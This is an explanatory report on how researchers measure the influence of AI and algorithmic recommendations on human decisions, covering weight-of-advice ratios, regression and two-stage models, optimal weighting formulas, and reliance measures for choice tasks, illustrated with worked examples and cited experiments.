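# How far AI recommendations shift human decisions, and how the shift is measured

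## What does it mean for a recommendation to shift a decision?

A sales manager expects to sell 200 units of a product next month. The company's forecasting program predicts 300. The manager considers both figures and settles on 240.

People in many lines of work now decide this way, seeing a machine's output but making the final decision themselves. The output is a recommendation, whether it is a number, a category, a score or a proposed action. The manager's 200 is an initial judgement, the answer a person gives before seeing the recommendation. The shift is the difference between the decision a person makes with the recommendation and the one they would have made without it. For the manager, the shift appears to be 40 units, or 0.4 of the distance from 200 to 300. Researchers call this share the weight of advice.

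Suppose a manager writes down 200 units, sees a program's recommendation, and settles on 240. The 40-unit difference measures the recommendation's effect only if the manager would have stayed at 200 without it. The manager might instead have gone over the order book again and ended at 215, in which case the program accounts for 25 of the 40 units. Writing down the 200 may also have affected the final figure, since people can be slow to leave a number they have committed to. Nobody observes the decision the manager would have made without the recommendation, so a researcher has to estimate it, for instance by withholding the recommendation from a randomly chosen group.

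At work, there is often no initial judgement to compare with the final decision. In supply-chain companies, a computer system usually produces the first forecast and demand planners then adjust it (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*). Suppose a planner sees a forecast of 300 units and cuts it to 240. The company's records will show the 60-unit cut. But if the planner would have forecast 200 alone, the system also raised the final figure by 40, and the records won't show that.

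This report covers decisions outside medicine, which has a large literature of its own, and only those in which a person has the final say. *Advice from artificial intelligence* (2024), a review of research on AI advisers, similarly excludes systems that act by themselves or that act unless a human overseer steps in. A court's risk score that a judge reads before ruling on bail counts as a recommendation here, but a program that blocks a card payment until a bank employee reverses the block does not.

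Advice between people includes more than recommendations. *Is It Best to Have It All* (Chang, 2014), a thesis on conflicting expert advice, lists five kinds: a recommendation for an option, a recommendation against one, neutral information, help with how to decide, and emotional support. Most measures in this field need advice that names an answer, because they track whether people agree with that answer or move toward it.

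### Agreement, movement, trust and benefit

People discussing a machine's "influence" tend to conflate four things, any of which can occur without the others. Agreement means that the final decision matches the recommendation. Movement is the change from the person's initial judgement toward the recommendation. Trust is the person's attitude to the machine, and benefit is an improvement in the decision.

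Agreement is the easiest to count and probably the most misleading. The agreement fraction is the share of all final decisions that match the recommendation. Take a clerk who sorts 100 applications into "accept" and "reject":

- Without the recommendation, 90 of the clerk's decisions match the machine's.
- With the recommendation, the clerk makes the same 100 decisions, and 90 match.

The agreement fraction is 90 percent, but the shift is zero. The clerk and the machine may have read the same forms and drawn the same obvious conclusions. In the sales manager's case, agreement is zero because 240 does not match 300, yet the manager moved by 40 units.

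Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues (2024) note in *A Survey of AI Reliance* that when a person's own answer matches the machine's, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the machine. Some researchers therefore look only at cases where the two disagreed at first. The switch fraction is the share of those cases in which the person changes to the recommended answer. The clerk disagreed with the machine in ten cases and never switched, so the switch fraction is zero, as it should be.

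Counting only changed answers can miss part of a recommendation's effect, though. A recommendation that matches what a person already thinks can still make that person surer, turning a hesitant "reject" into a firm one, and perhaps quicker to stop checking. Chang cites a suggestion from the psychologists Silvia Bonaccio and Reeshad Dalal that studies of choices should record changes in confidence as well as changes of answer.

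Trust is an attitude, while reliance is the observed behaviour of following the recommendation. Eckhardt and colleagues illustrate the difference with COMPAS, a system that classifies criminal defendants by their risk of reoffending. A judge may distrust it after a bad experience and still base a sentence on it, for lack of an alternative or to hand over some of the responsibility. Older work often did not separate the two. In 1995, the aviation psychologist Christopher Wickens, whom the survey quotes, defined a pilot's trust by both the pilot's beliefs about the automation and the pilot's behaviour. Some philosophers deny that anyone can trust an inanimate object. Because people can rely on a system they distrust, a questionnaire about trust is no substitute for a record of what they did.

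Whether a shift helps depends on the outcome. The manager's move from 200 to 240 reduces the forecast error if actual sales are above 220 and increases it if they are below. The same 40-unit shift cuts the error from 90 to 50 if the company sells 290 units, but raises it from 10 to 30 if the company sells 210.

Over-reliance means following the machine more than would give the best decisions, and under-reliance means following it less. Many studies use a simpler measure, counting each acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance and each rejection of right advice as under-reliance. Designers usually aim for complementary performance, in which the person and the machine together do better than either would alone. A person can improve a great deal with the machine's help and still fall short of this if the machine alone would have done even better.

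### The judge-advisor experiment

The standard way to observe a shift in a decision comes from research on advice between people. *Use of experts in complex decision making* (Brehmer and Hagafors, 1986) proposed an experimental set-up for studying "staff work", in which a decision maker draws on experts. The version that spread is called the judge-advisor system, and later writers generally credit it to *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (Sniezek and Buckley, 1995). The "judge" is whoever must make the decision, and the "advisor" is whoever gives an opinion without the power to decide.

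In this procedure, the judge gives an initial judgement, receives advice, and then gives a final judgement. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, used a simple version with 30 students and 15 questions about the dates of historical events, such as when the Suez Canal first opened. Students typed a best estimate for every question. After finishing the whole series, they saw each question again with their own earlier answer and another student's answer, and entered a final estimate. In Yaniv's sample screen, the student's own estimate is 1905 and that of "advisor K" is 1830. The computer drew the advice at random from earlier students' answers and never displayed the correct date. Students earned a small bonus for each final estimate that was more accurate than average.

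The sample screen also shows why advice can help even when the advisor knows no more than the judge. The canal opened in 1869, so one estimate is 36 years too late and the other is 39 years too early, but their midpoint is off by less than two years.

The students in Yaniv's study moved their estimates an average of 0.27 of the way to the advice, short of the midpoint. Even so, their estimates became more accurate, with mean error falling from 56.2 years to 44.8.

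In a later experiment in the same paper, advice shifted people's estimates without clearly making them more accurate. For 76 new participants, the computer generated the advice by adding a fixed number of years to each person's own estimate or subtracting it. Half of this advice pointed toward the true date and half away from it, so it carried no knowledge of the date. The average weights participants gave it still ranged from 0.23 to 0.38 across the various groups and distances, much like before. Their mean error fell only from 65.6 years to 63.4, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Participants did not follow the advice blindly, since they gave somewhat more weight to advice that pointed the right way. But the weights alone were not enough to tell whether the advice was useful.

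A judge may move toward advice without thinking the advisor is right, and the size of the shift does not show the motive. Harvey and Fischer, in *Taking Advice* (1997), trained people to different levels on a judgement task and then offered them advice. Everyone took more advice from advisors with more experience than their own, which looks like an effort to be accurate. Yet even experienced judges took some advice from novices, apparently because people are reluctant to reject help completely. Experienced judges also took about twice as much advice on the most important judgements, which Harvey and Fischer interpreted as a way of sharing responsibility when an error would have serious consequences.

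Researchers have varied the three steps. Chang distinguishes judgement tasks, where the answer is a quantity, from choice tasks, where the judge picks from a list. Researchers usually score choice tasks by whether the final choice matches the advice. Chang cites Sniezek and Buckley's own study as an example, so this tradition included a measure of agreement from early on. Some experiments also skip the initial judgement. Sequential designs collect it before showing the recommendation, while concurrent designs show the recommendation from the start. A concurrent design is closer to how the planner works, but it provides no initial judgement to compare with each person's final one.

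These results may not carry over to workplaces. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covers 143 articles on human advice, of which about 82 percent used laboratory experiments and 22 percent used field data (some used both). In the typical experiment, students or other laypeople receive a stranger's opinion whether they want it or not, and decide within minutes for a small payment. In studies inside organisations, managers choose whom to ask, know their advisors and may deliberate for months. Those studies mostly rely on what people recall about seeking advice, so they give better evidence of who consults whom than of how far the advice shifted anyone's decision.

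### Cockpits, control rooms and AI

Engineers and psychologists who worked on automation approached the question as a safety problem. They typically studied pilots or plant operators who monitor instruments with the help of an automated aid. These operators may have no numerical opinion to revise, but they must notice faults and respond correctly, so the natural measure is a count of errors. In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley gave the field the terms "misuse", for relying on automation too much, and "disuse", for neglecting it, which Eckhardt and colleagues still build on.

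Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion instead of checking for oneself. *Automation*, a report by Skitka for NASA, divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. An omission error happens when a person misses a problem because the aid didn't flag it. A commission error happens when a person follows a wrong instruction from the aid, either without checking other available information or despite what that information shows.

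Skitka tested 80 students on a simplified flight simulator. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and a set of gauges for 100 events that required a button press. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Skitka had warned this group that the aid could fail and that the other instruments were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

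With the aid, students handled 88.67 of the 100 events correctly on average, against 83.68 without it. But on the six events that the aid failed to announce, they missed 2.44, while the unaided group missed 0.18. Comparing the two groups gives an estimate of the shift. The aid improved performance overall but made it much worse on the events it failed to announce. Students also committed commission errors, following 3.92 of the six wrong instructions on average. This figure is harder to interpret because people without an aid have no instructions to follow, so there is no unaided baseline.

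The same students relied on the aid without trusting it much. Its instructions were right 94 percent of the time. The students estimated about 82 percent, but still followed most of the wrong instructions.

Research on human-AI interaction drew on both traditions, and forecasting studies provided an early link. In *The relative influence of advice from human experts and statistical methods*, Önkal, Goodwin and colleagues gave people identical stock-price forecasts labelled as coming from either a human expert or a statistical method. Researchers later used the term "algorithm aversion" for giving the same advice less weight because it comes from a machine, and "algorithm appreciation" for giving it more weight for that reason.

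The two traditions also led to two ways of counting over-reliance, and Eckhardt and colleagues treat this split as a source of major disagreement. Suppose a machine gives the wrong answer in 20 yes-or-no cases. In 8 of them, the person would have made the same mistake alone. In the other 12, the person starts out right but switches to the machine's wrong answer in 4. Counting every acceptance of wrong advice, as the automation tradition does, gives 12 instances of over-reliance, while counting only changes from a right answer to a wrong one, as the advice tradition suggests, gives 4.

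## How is the shift measured when the answer is a number?

The weight of advice, which came to 0.4 for the sales manager, is a ratio of two distances:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

For the manager, that is (240 − 200) / (300 − 200) = 0.4. A manager who ignores the forecast scores 0, and one who adopts it scores 1. The formula also works when the advice is lower than the initial judgement. A manager who starts at 300, sees a forecast of 200 and settles on 260 has moved −40 out of −100, which is again 0.4. The final figure is a weighted average of the forecast and the initial judgement. In the first example, this is 0.4 × 300 + 0.6 × 200 = 240.

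Later researchers usually credit the measure to Harvey and Fischer's 1997 experiments. It is appealing because it has no units, so researchers can compare guesses about historical dates with forecasts of sales. But it also hides the size of the shift. A manager who moves 4 units toward a forecast 10 units away also scores 0.4, though the change would hardly affect the warehouse's stock. In experiments with human advisors, the average score is often around 0.3.

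### Where the ratio breaks

If the manager's initial judgement and the forecast are both 300, the formula divides by zero. A better formula would not help because, as with the clerk, we cannot tell whether someone who already agreed with the advice relied on it. *Belief Revision and Delusions*, a study of advice taking by people with schizophrenia, excluded from its analysis the 2.33 percent of initial answers that equalled the advice.

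A first estimate close to the forecast can distort the average more than an exact match does, because the weight can still be calculated. Suppose the manager begins at 295, sees a forecast of 300 and ends at 310. The weight is 15/5, or 3, as if the manager had given the forecast three times its full weight. More likely, the manager remembered a late order. If nine other managers each have a weight of 0.4, this one case raises the average of the ten from 0.4 to 0.66.

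The ratio can also be negative. A manager who starts at 200, sees advice of 300 and ends at 190 has a weight of −0.1. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice to pathologists, interprets negative values as a sign of distrust, for example because the person suspects the advice is biased. The person could equally have changed their mind for reasons unrelated to the advice. Some researchers avoid negative values by ignoring the direction of both distances, as in *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*. That seems worse to me than keeping the negative values, because a move away from the advice, from 200 to 190, then counts the same as a move toward it, from 200 to 210.

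### Cleaning the data

Researchers usually truncate the weights, setting negative values to 0 and values above 1 to 1. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) did this in *Algorithm appreciation*, in experiments that compared advice labelled as human with the same advice labelled as algorithmic. The argument for truncation is that nobody can sensibly give advice more than full weight, and that overshooting is rare. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* reports that it occurred in about 6 percent of cases in earlier research.

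Overshooting can make sense, though, when the answer expresses confidence. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2021), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, had people mark their answers on a slider running from "definitely" one label to "definitely" the other. Someone who leans toward a label and learns that the advisor does too may end up surer than either was before. The researchers therefore capped weights at 5 instead of 1.

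Truncation can also distort how people appear to use advice. In a study by Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, 89 people saw displays of blue and orange pixels. They estimated the proportion of each colour on a slider, saw a machine's recommendation, and answered again. About 26 percent of the weights fell outside the range from 0 to 1. Truncating them gave the histogram tall peaks at 0 and 1 that were not in the raw data. These peaks made it look as if many people had ignored the machine or copied it exactly.

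Love and colleagues attribute this mostly to imprecise mouse movements, which matter more when the advice is close to the initial answer. With truncation, such slips can produce a positive average weight even when people ignore the advice. Suppose everyone in a group starts at 295, sees advice of 300, and tries to enter 295 again, but half land on 290 and half on 300. Their weights are −1 and 1, which correctly average 0. Truncation changes the −1 to 0 and leaves the 1 alone, so the average becomes 0.5.

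Another option is to exclude cases where the initial judgement was already close to the advice. This removes the most extreme ratios, but the results then leave out people who nearly agreed with the machine, and the researcher has to choose the cut-off.

### One data set, two weights

Regression estimates the weight without dividing case by case. The researcher plots each person's movement (final − initial) against the gap (advice − initial) and fits a straight line through zero, whose slope is the estimated weight. A case with a small gap, such as 5 units, has very little effect on the slope. Love and colleagues suggest using this slope in place of the average truncated weight.

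The slope and the average can differ a good deal, because the usual fitting method, least squares, weights each case's ratio by the square of its gap. Take two forecasts:

- With a gap of 100 units, the manager moves 60, a weight of 0.6.
- With a gap of 20 units, the manager moves 4, a weight of 0.2.

The average weight is 0.4, but the regression slope is about 0.58 because the wide gap counts 25 times as much as the narrow one in the regression.

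*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) shows the same thing with real data. In its "City Manager Game", 69 participants forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a municipal grant programme, before and after seeing a recommendation. The researchers had fixed all the numbers in advance, but they labelled each recommendation as coming from an enterprise AI (the city's own decision-support system), a personal AI (an outside assistant) or a human expert. Each participant completed two rounds with each source alone.

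| Label on the advice | Fitted weight (regression) | Average weight of advice |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.44 |

For the personal AI, the same forecasts give a weight of 0.55 or 0.41, depending on the measure. The enterprise AI has the most influence by one measure and the least by the other. For the averages, Liu and Sinchaisri dropped gaps below five units and truncated the ratios, but using other cut-offs or no truncation moved the averages for the two AI labels by no more than 0.01. The two measures differ because the regression uses squared gaps. Participants tended to move a larger share of the way in rounds where the advice was far from their own forecast, and those rounds dominate the regression.

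Neither ranking is strong evidence about the effect of the labels. The 95 percent interval for the enterprise AI's fitted weight runs from 0.42 to 0.79 and overlaps heavily with the other labels' intervals, and the differences between the averages are small enough to be due to chance. Each label also came with its own forecasting tasks, in a fixed order, so a difference could come from the tasks.

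Which figure to use depends on the purpose. The average describes the typical case, counting a small disagreement as much as a large one. The slope is more useful to a company that wants to know how many units the system adds to or removes from its forecasts, because large disagreements account for most of those units. But the slope assumes that people give the same weight to advice whether it is near their own estimate or far from it. Love and colleagues checked this for each of their 89 participants. A straight line fitted 63 of them best in the first phase and 50 in the last. A curve fitted the rest better, as they gave distant advice either more weight or less.

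Even a plain average depends on whether it includes people who changed nothing. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment on pension portfolios, investors who changed their portfolios moved 0.51 of the way to the AI's recommendation on average. Another 77 investors changed nothing, and including them as zeros lowers the average to 0.41. A portfolio consists of several numbers, so an investor can also change the mix without getting closer to the recommended one. The experiment's measure counts only the part of each change that is in the direction of the recommendation.

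Regression can also handle several pieces of advice at once, which the simple ratio cannot. If a manager begins at 200, sees forecasts of 250 and 300, and ends at 240, that one case doesn't show how much each forecast contributed. Over many cases, a regression can separate their effects, provided the gaps between the manager's initial number and the two forecasts do not always rise and fall together. When participants in the City Manager Game saw both AI recommendations, the fitted weights were 0.37 for the enterprise AI, 0.28 for the personal AI and 0.35 for the participant's own initial forecast.

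Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena*, go further and let the weight vary. Rebholz (2023) gives the basic equation:

final = w × advice + (1 − w) × initial + error

Here w has one part common to all participants and tasks, one specific to the participant and one specific to the task. Separating them helps researchers avoid mistaking the influence of an unusually stubborn participant or an unusually hard question for an effect of the advice. They can then add a feature they want to study, such as the label on the advice, and estimate how much it changes w.

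### An average that nobody chose

Suppose ten managers all start at 200 units and see a forecast of 300. Five ignore it (a weight of 0), three adopt it (a weight of 1) and two go halfway, to 250 (a weight of 0.5). Their average weight is 0.4 and their average final forecast is 240, the same as the manager's in the original example. But "managers move 40 percent of the way" describes none of the ten, and neither does the median weight of 0.25.

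The psychologists Jack Soll and Richard Larrick pointed out this problem in 2009, after finding that weights in their experiments clustered around 0, 0.5 and 1. It matters because the right response can differ even when the average is the same. If half the staff never use a forecast, a company might ask whether they have reason to distrust it, but that question is less pressing if everyone uses it a little.

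Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, present a model that separates these behaviours. It has two stages:

1. The person declines the advice (weight 0), adopts it (weight 1) or compromises.
2. A person who compromises then chooses a weight somewhere between 0 and 1.

For the first stage, the model estimates the odds of declining and of adopting, each relative to compromising. Among the ten managers those odds are 5 to 2 and 3 to 2, or 2.5 and 1.5. Dividing by the total, 2.5 + 1.5 + 1 = 5, gives probabilities of 0.5 for declining, 0.3 for adopting and 0.2 for compromising. For the second stage, the model fits a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1, with one parameter for the average compromise and another for how tightly compromises cluster around it. The overall average weight is then

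P(adopt) + P(compromise) × average compromise = 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.4

Anything that might affect advice taking, such as the distance to the advice, can enter each stage separately. When Himmelstein and Budescu reanalysed the data of Logg and colleagues, they found that the label "algorithm" made people more likely to adopt the advice in the first stage but did not explain how far the compromisers moved. Vodrahalli and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with their own two-stage model. Between 34 and 54.5 percent of answers changed after advice, depending on the task, and the label had more effect on whether people changed their answer than on how far they moved once they did.

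In *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations*, Chinese participants gave advice more weight than German participants did, mainly because they more often averaged it with their own judgement. Comparing only the two mean weights would not have shown whether Chinese participants averaged more often or were more willing to copy the advisor.

In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues applied the two-stage approach to more than 100,000 observations from 49 judge-advisor studies, which is the broadest evidence on how common each behaviour is. Compromising was the most common response overall, and full adoption was fairly rare. But the studies differed widely, as did the people within them, and in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised. Researchers therefore can't tell from a mean weight of 0.3 in a new experiment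 which mixture of behaviours produced it, and they have to show the whole distribution.

The model needs a clear line between declining and making a very small move. That line is easy to draw when people type numbers, since someone who keeps an estimate of 200 types 200 again. On a slider, hardly anyone returns to exactly the same point. Truncating the data of Love and colleagues would have counted many people as declining or adopting the advice when their mouse had only slipped. Vodrahalli and colleagues handled this by ignoring any movement smaller than the width of the slider's knob, 3.5 percent of the scale.

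### The best weight

None of these measures says how far a person ought to move. For that, one needs to know how accurate the person and the machine are. Suppose both are unbiased, meaning that their errors average out to zero over many cases, and that their errors are independent, so that knowing one tells you nothing about the other. Write σ(human) and σ(machine) for the spreads (standard deviations) of their errors. If the person gives the machine a weight of w, the error in the final figure is

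(1 − w) × human error + w × machine error

Because the errors are independent, the variance of the final error, its average squared size, is

(1 − w)² σ²(human) + w² σ²(machine)

To find the w that makes this smallest, set its derivative with respect to w to zero:

−2(1 − w) σ²(human) + 2w σ²(machine) = 0

Solving for w gives

w = σ²(human) / (σ²(human) + σ²(machine))

If the manager and the program are equally accurate, the best weight on the program's forecast is 0.5. The common benchmark of moving halfway comes from this case, and it suits advice from a randomly chosen peer. If the manager's errors have a spread of 20 units and the program's a spread of 10, the best weight is 400/(400 + 100), or 0.8. A simple program could achieve that spread by averaging four independent forecasts, each as accurate as the manager's.

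With these spreads, the choice of weight makes a considerable difference:

| Weight on the program | Spread of final errors |
|---|---|
| 0 (manager alone) | 20.0 |
| 0.3 | 14.3 |
| 0.5 | 11.2 |
| 0.8 | 8.9 |
| 1 (program alone) | 10.0 |

A manager who moves 0.3 of the way toward the program's forecast improves a lot but still does worse than the program alone, as does one who moves halfway. Moving 0.8 of the way beats both the manager alone and the program alone, because the manager's forecast, though less accurate, still adds some information.

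Liu and Sinchaisri use the same formula to model how people behave, replacing the true error spreads with the spreads people believe are true. On this interpretation, the fitted weight of 0.55 for the personal AI means that participants treated it as slightly more accurate than themselves. This makes sense only if people average their own estimate with the AI's, because the formula implies that anyone who declines the advice believes the AI's errors are infinitely large.

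Independence is often the weakest assumption. A manager and a program may both rely on last year's sales, and both will then miss a competitor's closure. With a correlation of ρ between their errors, the best weight becomes

w = (σ²(human) − ρ σ(human) σ(machine)) / (σ²(human) + σ²(machine) − 2ρ σ(human) σ(machine))

For spreads of 20 and 10, a correlation of 0.25 raises the best weight from 0.8 to about 0.88. At a correlation of 0.5, the best weight is 1 and the manager's own forecast adds nothing. Above 0.5, the best weight is greater than 1, so the manager should move past the program's figure, an adjustment that truncation would erase.

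When two forecasters are equally accurate, correlation between their errors leaves the best weight at 0.5 but reduces the benefit of averaging. If each has a spread of 20, averaging reduces it to 14.1 when their errors are independent, but only to 17.3 when the errors have a correlation of 0.5. Larrick and Soll (2006), in *Intuitions about combining opinions*, attribute the gain from averaging to bracketing, where two estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth, as the two guesses about the Suez Canal did. Forecasters whose errors are correlated bracket the truth less often.

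To estimate the best weight, a company needs past forecasts from both the manager and the program, along with the sales that followed. The manager must have made those forecasts without seeing the program's. Otherwise the advice will have made their errors more similar, and the company will underestimate how much the manager can add.

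## How is the shift measured when the answer is a choice?

Many recommendations name an option, such as "approve" or "reject", instead of a number. A person can't move partway from one option to the other, so in each case their final answer either matches the recommendation or doesn't. Researchers therefore count cases, and their measures differ in which cases they count and which total they divide by.

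Suppose an insurance claims handler judges whether each of 100 claims is genuine, then sees a program's answer and gives a final answer. Investigators later determine which claims were genuine.

| First answers | Claims | Handler switches | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Only the program right | 20 | 12 | 12 |
| Only the handler right | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
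| Total | 100 | 16 | 78 |

The handler's first answers are right 70 times and the program's 80 times. After seeing the program's answers, the handler is right 78 times.

### Agreements and switches

agreement fraction = final decisions that match the recommendation / all final decisions

The handler's final answer matches the program's on the 60 claims both got right, the 10 both got wrong and the 16 where the handler switched. The agreement fraction is therefore 86 percent, but 70 of the first answers already matched. Easy cases raise the fraction, so another 100 obvious claims that both judged correctly would have brought it to 93 percent with no change in how the handler dealt with the disputed ones.

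switch fraction = switches to the recommended answer / initial disagreements

This comes to 16/30, or 53 percent, and the obvious claims don't affect it. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) used both fractions in an experiment on logic questions and described them as common in the field.

The switch fraction doesn't measure whether the switches improved the handler's answers. Another handler might switch on only 6 of the 20 claims where the program alone was right, and on all 10 where it alone was wrong. The switch fraction is still 16/30, but this handler ends with 66 right answers, down from 70 at the start.

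When questions have more than two options, like the four-option questions in the experiment by He and colleagues, a participant and the AI can disagree and both be wrong. A participant who then switches to the AI's answer raises the switch fraction without changing accuracy. He and colleagues also measured accuracy on the initial disagreements alone. The claims handler's accuracy on these is 18/30, or 60 percent, while adopting every recommendation would have given 67 percent.

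### Wrong advice accepted, right advice rejected

The simplest measures that do consider correctness need only the recommendation, the final decision and the truth:

over-reliance rate = wrong recommendations accepted / all wrong recommendations = 14/20 = 70%

under-reliance rate = right recommendations rejected / all right recommendations = 8/80 = 10%

The handler had already given the wrong answer on 10 of the 14 claims before seeing the program's answer, so these figures overstate how gullible the handler was.

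The 10 percent is misleading too, because it makes the handler look more willing to accept correct advice than they were. On 60 of the 80 claims where the program was right, it only repeated what the handler already thought. On the other 20, the handler started with a wrong answer and rejected the program's correction 8 times, or 40 percent of the time.

### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

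Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of measures that use only the cases where either the person or the machine was right at first, but not both:

relative AI reliance = switches to right advice / cases where the person was first wrong and the machine right = 12/20 = 0.6

relative self-reliance = right answers kept against wrong advice / cases where the person was first right and the machine wrong = 6/10 = 0.6

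Like the switch fraction, both measures leave out cases where the person and the machine agreed from the start. They do so even when the person then abandons the shared answer, because Schemmer and colleagues doubt that "reliance" describes that change.

A score of 1 on both measures would be perfect, but they consider this a theoretical goal, since some machine errors follow no pattern that a person could learn to spot. (Decision theory offers a more attainable benchmark, the best decision anyone could make with the information available.)

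Neither score means much without the other. A person who never switches scores 1 on self-reliance and 0 on AI reliance. Someone who switches at random in 30 percent of disagreements will score about 0.7 and 0.3. Both pairs add up to 1, as they do for anyone who switches equally often whether the advice is right or wrong. A total above 1, such as the handler's 1.2, means that the person has some ability to tell right advice from wrong.

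Together with the number of cases of each kind, the scores also show whether the person improves on the machine. The handler loses 8 claims by rejecting right advice and gains 6 by overruling wrong advice, which is why the final score is 78 and not the program's 80. Schemmer and colleagues express this as a condition for beating the machine:

relative self-reliance × cases where only the person is right > (1 − relative AI reliance) × cases where only the machine is right

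For the handler, the left side is 0.6 × 10 = 6 and the right side is 0.4 × 20 = 8, so the condition fails. With relative self-reliance at 0.6, relative AI reliance would have to be above 0.7 for the condition to hold.

### The hotel review experiment

Schemmer and colleagues tried out the measures on 200 people recruited online and analysed the data from 199. Participants judged whether each of 16 hotel reviews was genuine or fake. They gave an answer and a confidence rating, saw the AI's answer, and could then revise their own answer and rating. About half of them also saw an explanation that highlighted in colour the words that had most influenced the AI's answer. The AI normally classified about 86 percent of such reviews correctly, but the researchers chose the 16 so that it was right on exactly half.

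| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy of final answers | 53.9% | 56.3% |

Schemmer and colleagues took the 71.9 percent as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. That is doubtful, because the two scores in the first column add up to 1.01, and switching at random would give a total of about 1. Without explanations, people switched in 30 percent of disagreements when the AI was right and in 28 percent when it was wrong. They kept most of their right answers because they usually stayed with their own answer, whether or not the AI was right.

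The explanations raised relative AI reliance by 9 points, a result at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05). Schemmer and colleagues argue that people were not simply following the AI more often, since that would have significantly reduced relative self-reliance. But relative self-reliance did fall by 2.4 points, and the fact that this drop was not statistically significant is weak evidence that there was no real effect.

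The accuracy results better support their conclusion. People working alone were right slightly more than half the time and the AI was right exactly half the time, so following it more often indiscriminately would have lowered their accuracy. Instead, accuracy rose by 2.45 points after advice with explanations and fell by 1.56 points after advice without them, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02). However, neither group became reliably more accurate than it had been alone. In a later experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations did not measurably help people tell right advice from wrong.

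Relative measures can also rest on very few cases. In a study by He and colleagues, participants answered questions in batches of six, and the AI was wrong on two in each batch. Relative self-reliance uses only those of the two that the participant first answered correctly, so one person's score for a batch can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and a participant who first got both wrong has no score.

### Willingness and discernment

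A person can miss good advice because they rarely change their mind or because they can't recognise good advice when they see it. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, separate these with signal detection theory, a method for studying how people tell a signal from noise. The "hit rate" is how often a person switches when the machine is right, which is the same as relative AI reliance. The "false-alarm rate" is how often they switch when it is wrong, or 1 minus relative self-reliance. The standard formulas are

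discernment (d′) = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

reluctance (c) = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. The handler's rates are 0.6 and 0.4, whose z values are 0.25 and −0.25. Discernment is therefore about 0.5 and reluctance is 0, meaning no general tendency to accept or reject advice.

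Berger and colleagues applied this approach to more than 41,000 decisions from ten data sets, four of them medical. The tasks included spotting deepfakes and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. The person and the machine disagreed in about a third of cases. People adopted the machine's answer in 34 percent of the disagreements where the machine was right, and kept their own correct answer in 80 percent of those where it was wrong. For some data sets, the researchers had to estimate these rates from separate groups who worked without advice.

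Putting the average rates from both papers into the formulas gives a rough comparison:

| | Switches when machine is right | Switches when machine is wrong | Discernment | Reluctance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims handler | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0 |
| Berger and colleagues, ten data sets | 34% | 20% | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Schemmer and colleagues, no explanations | 30% | 28% | 0.04 | 0.56 |
| Schemmer and colleagues, explanations | 39% | 31% | 0.23 | 0.40 |

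People in the ten data sets told right advice from wrong nearly as well as the handler, but they were much less willing to switch. If the handler had their switching rates, the final score would be about 75 claims instead of 78. The hotel review participants who saw no explanations were about as reluctant to switch, but they could barely tell right advice from wrong. Persuading them to follow the AI more often would not have helped, because it was right only half the time.

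### Three definitions of appropriate reliance

Researchers have not settled on one set of measures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people followed AI advice when they should, and found three competing views of what to count. Ten studies took the "traditional" view, which counts how often people accept wrong advice or reject right advice. Another ten took the "appropriateness" view, using the relative measures of Schemmer and colleagues. Two took the "dominance" view, which measures whether the technology leads people to better or worse decisions.

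The three views classify the same behaviour differently. This is how they treat the 10 claims that both the handler and the program got wrong:

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not classified | Detrimental reliance |

In the dominance view, a switch from a wrong answer to a right one is "beneficial over-reliance", which most other researchers would call a success. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) gives the formulas for the view's two measures, which are both ratios of odds. The first divides the odds of rejecting right advice after a wrong first answer by the odds of accepting it. For the handler, this is (8/92) / (12/88), or 0.64. The second, labelled "automation bias", divides the odds of giving up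 a right answer for wrong advice by the odds of keeping it. For the handler, this is (4/96) / (6/94), or 0.65. Values below 1 are good for both measures.

These odds are calculated over all 100 claims, so adding easy claims changes them slightly. As the number of easy claims grows, both odds ratios approach 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. This value follows from the relative measures, so the odds ratios add little, at least for this handler.

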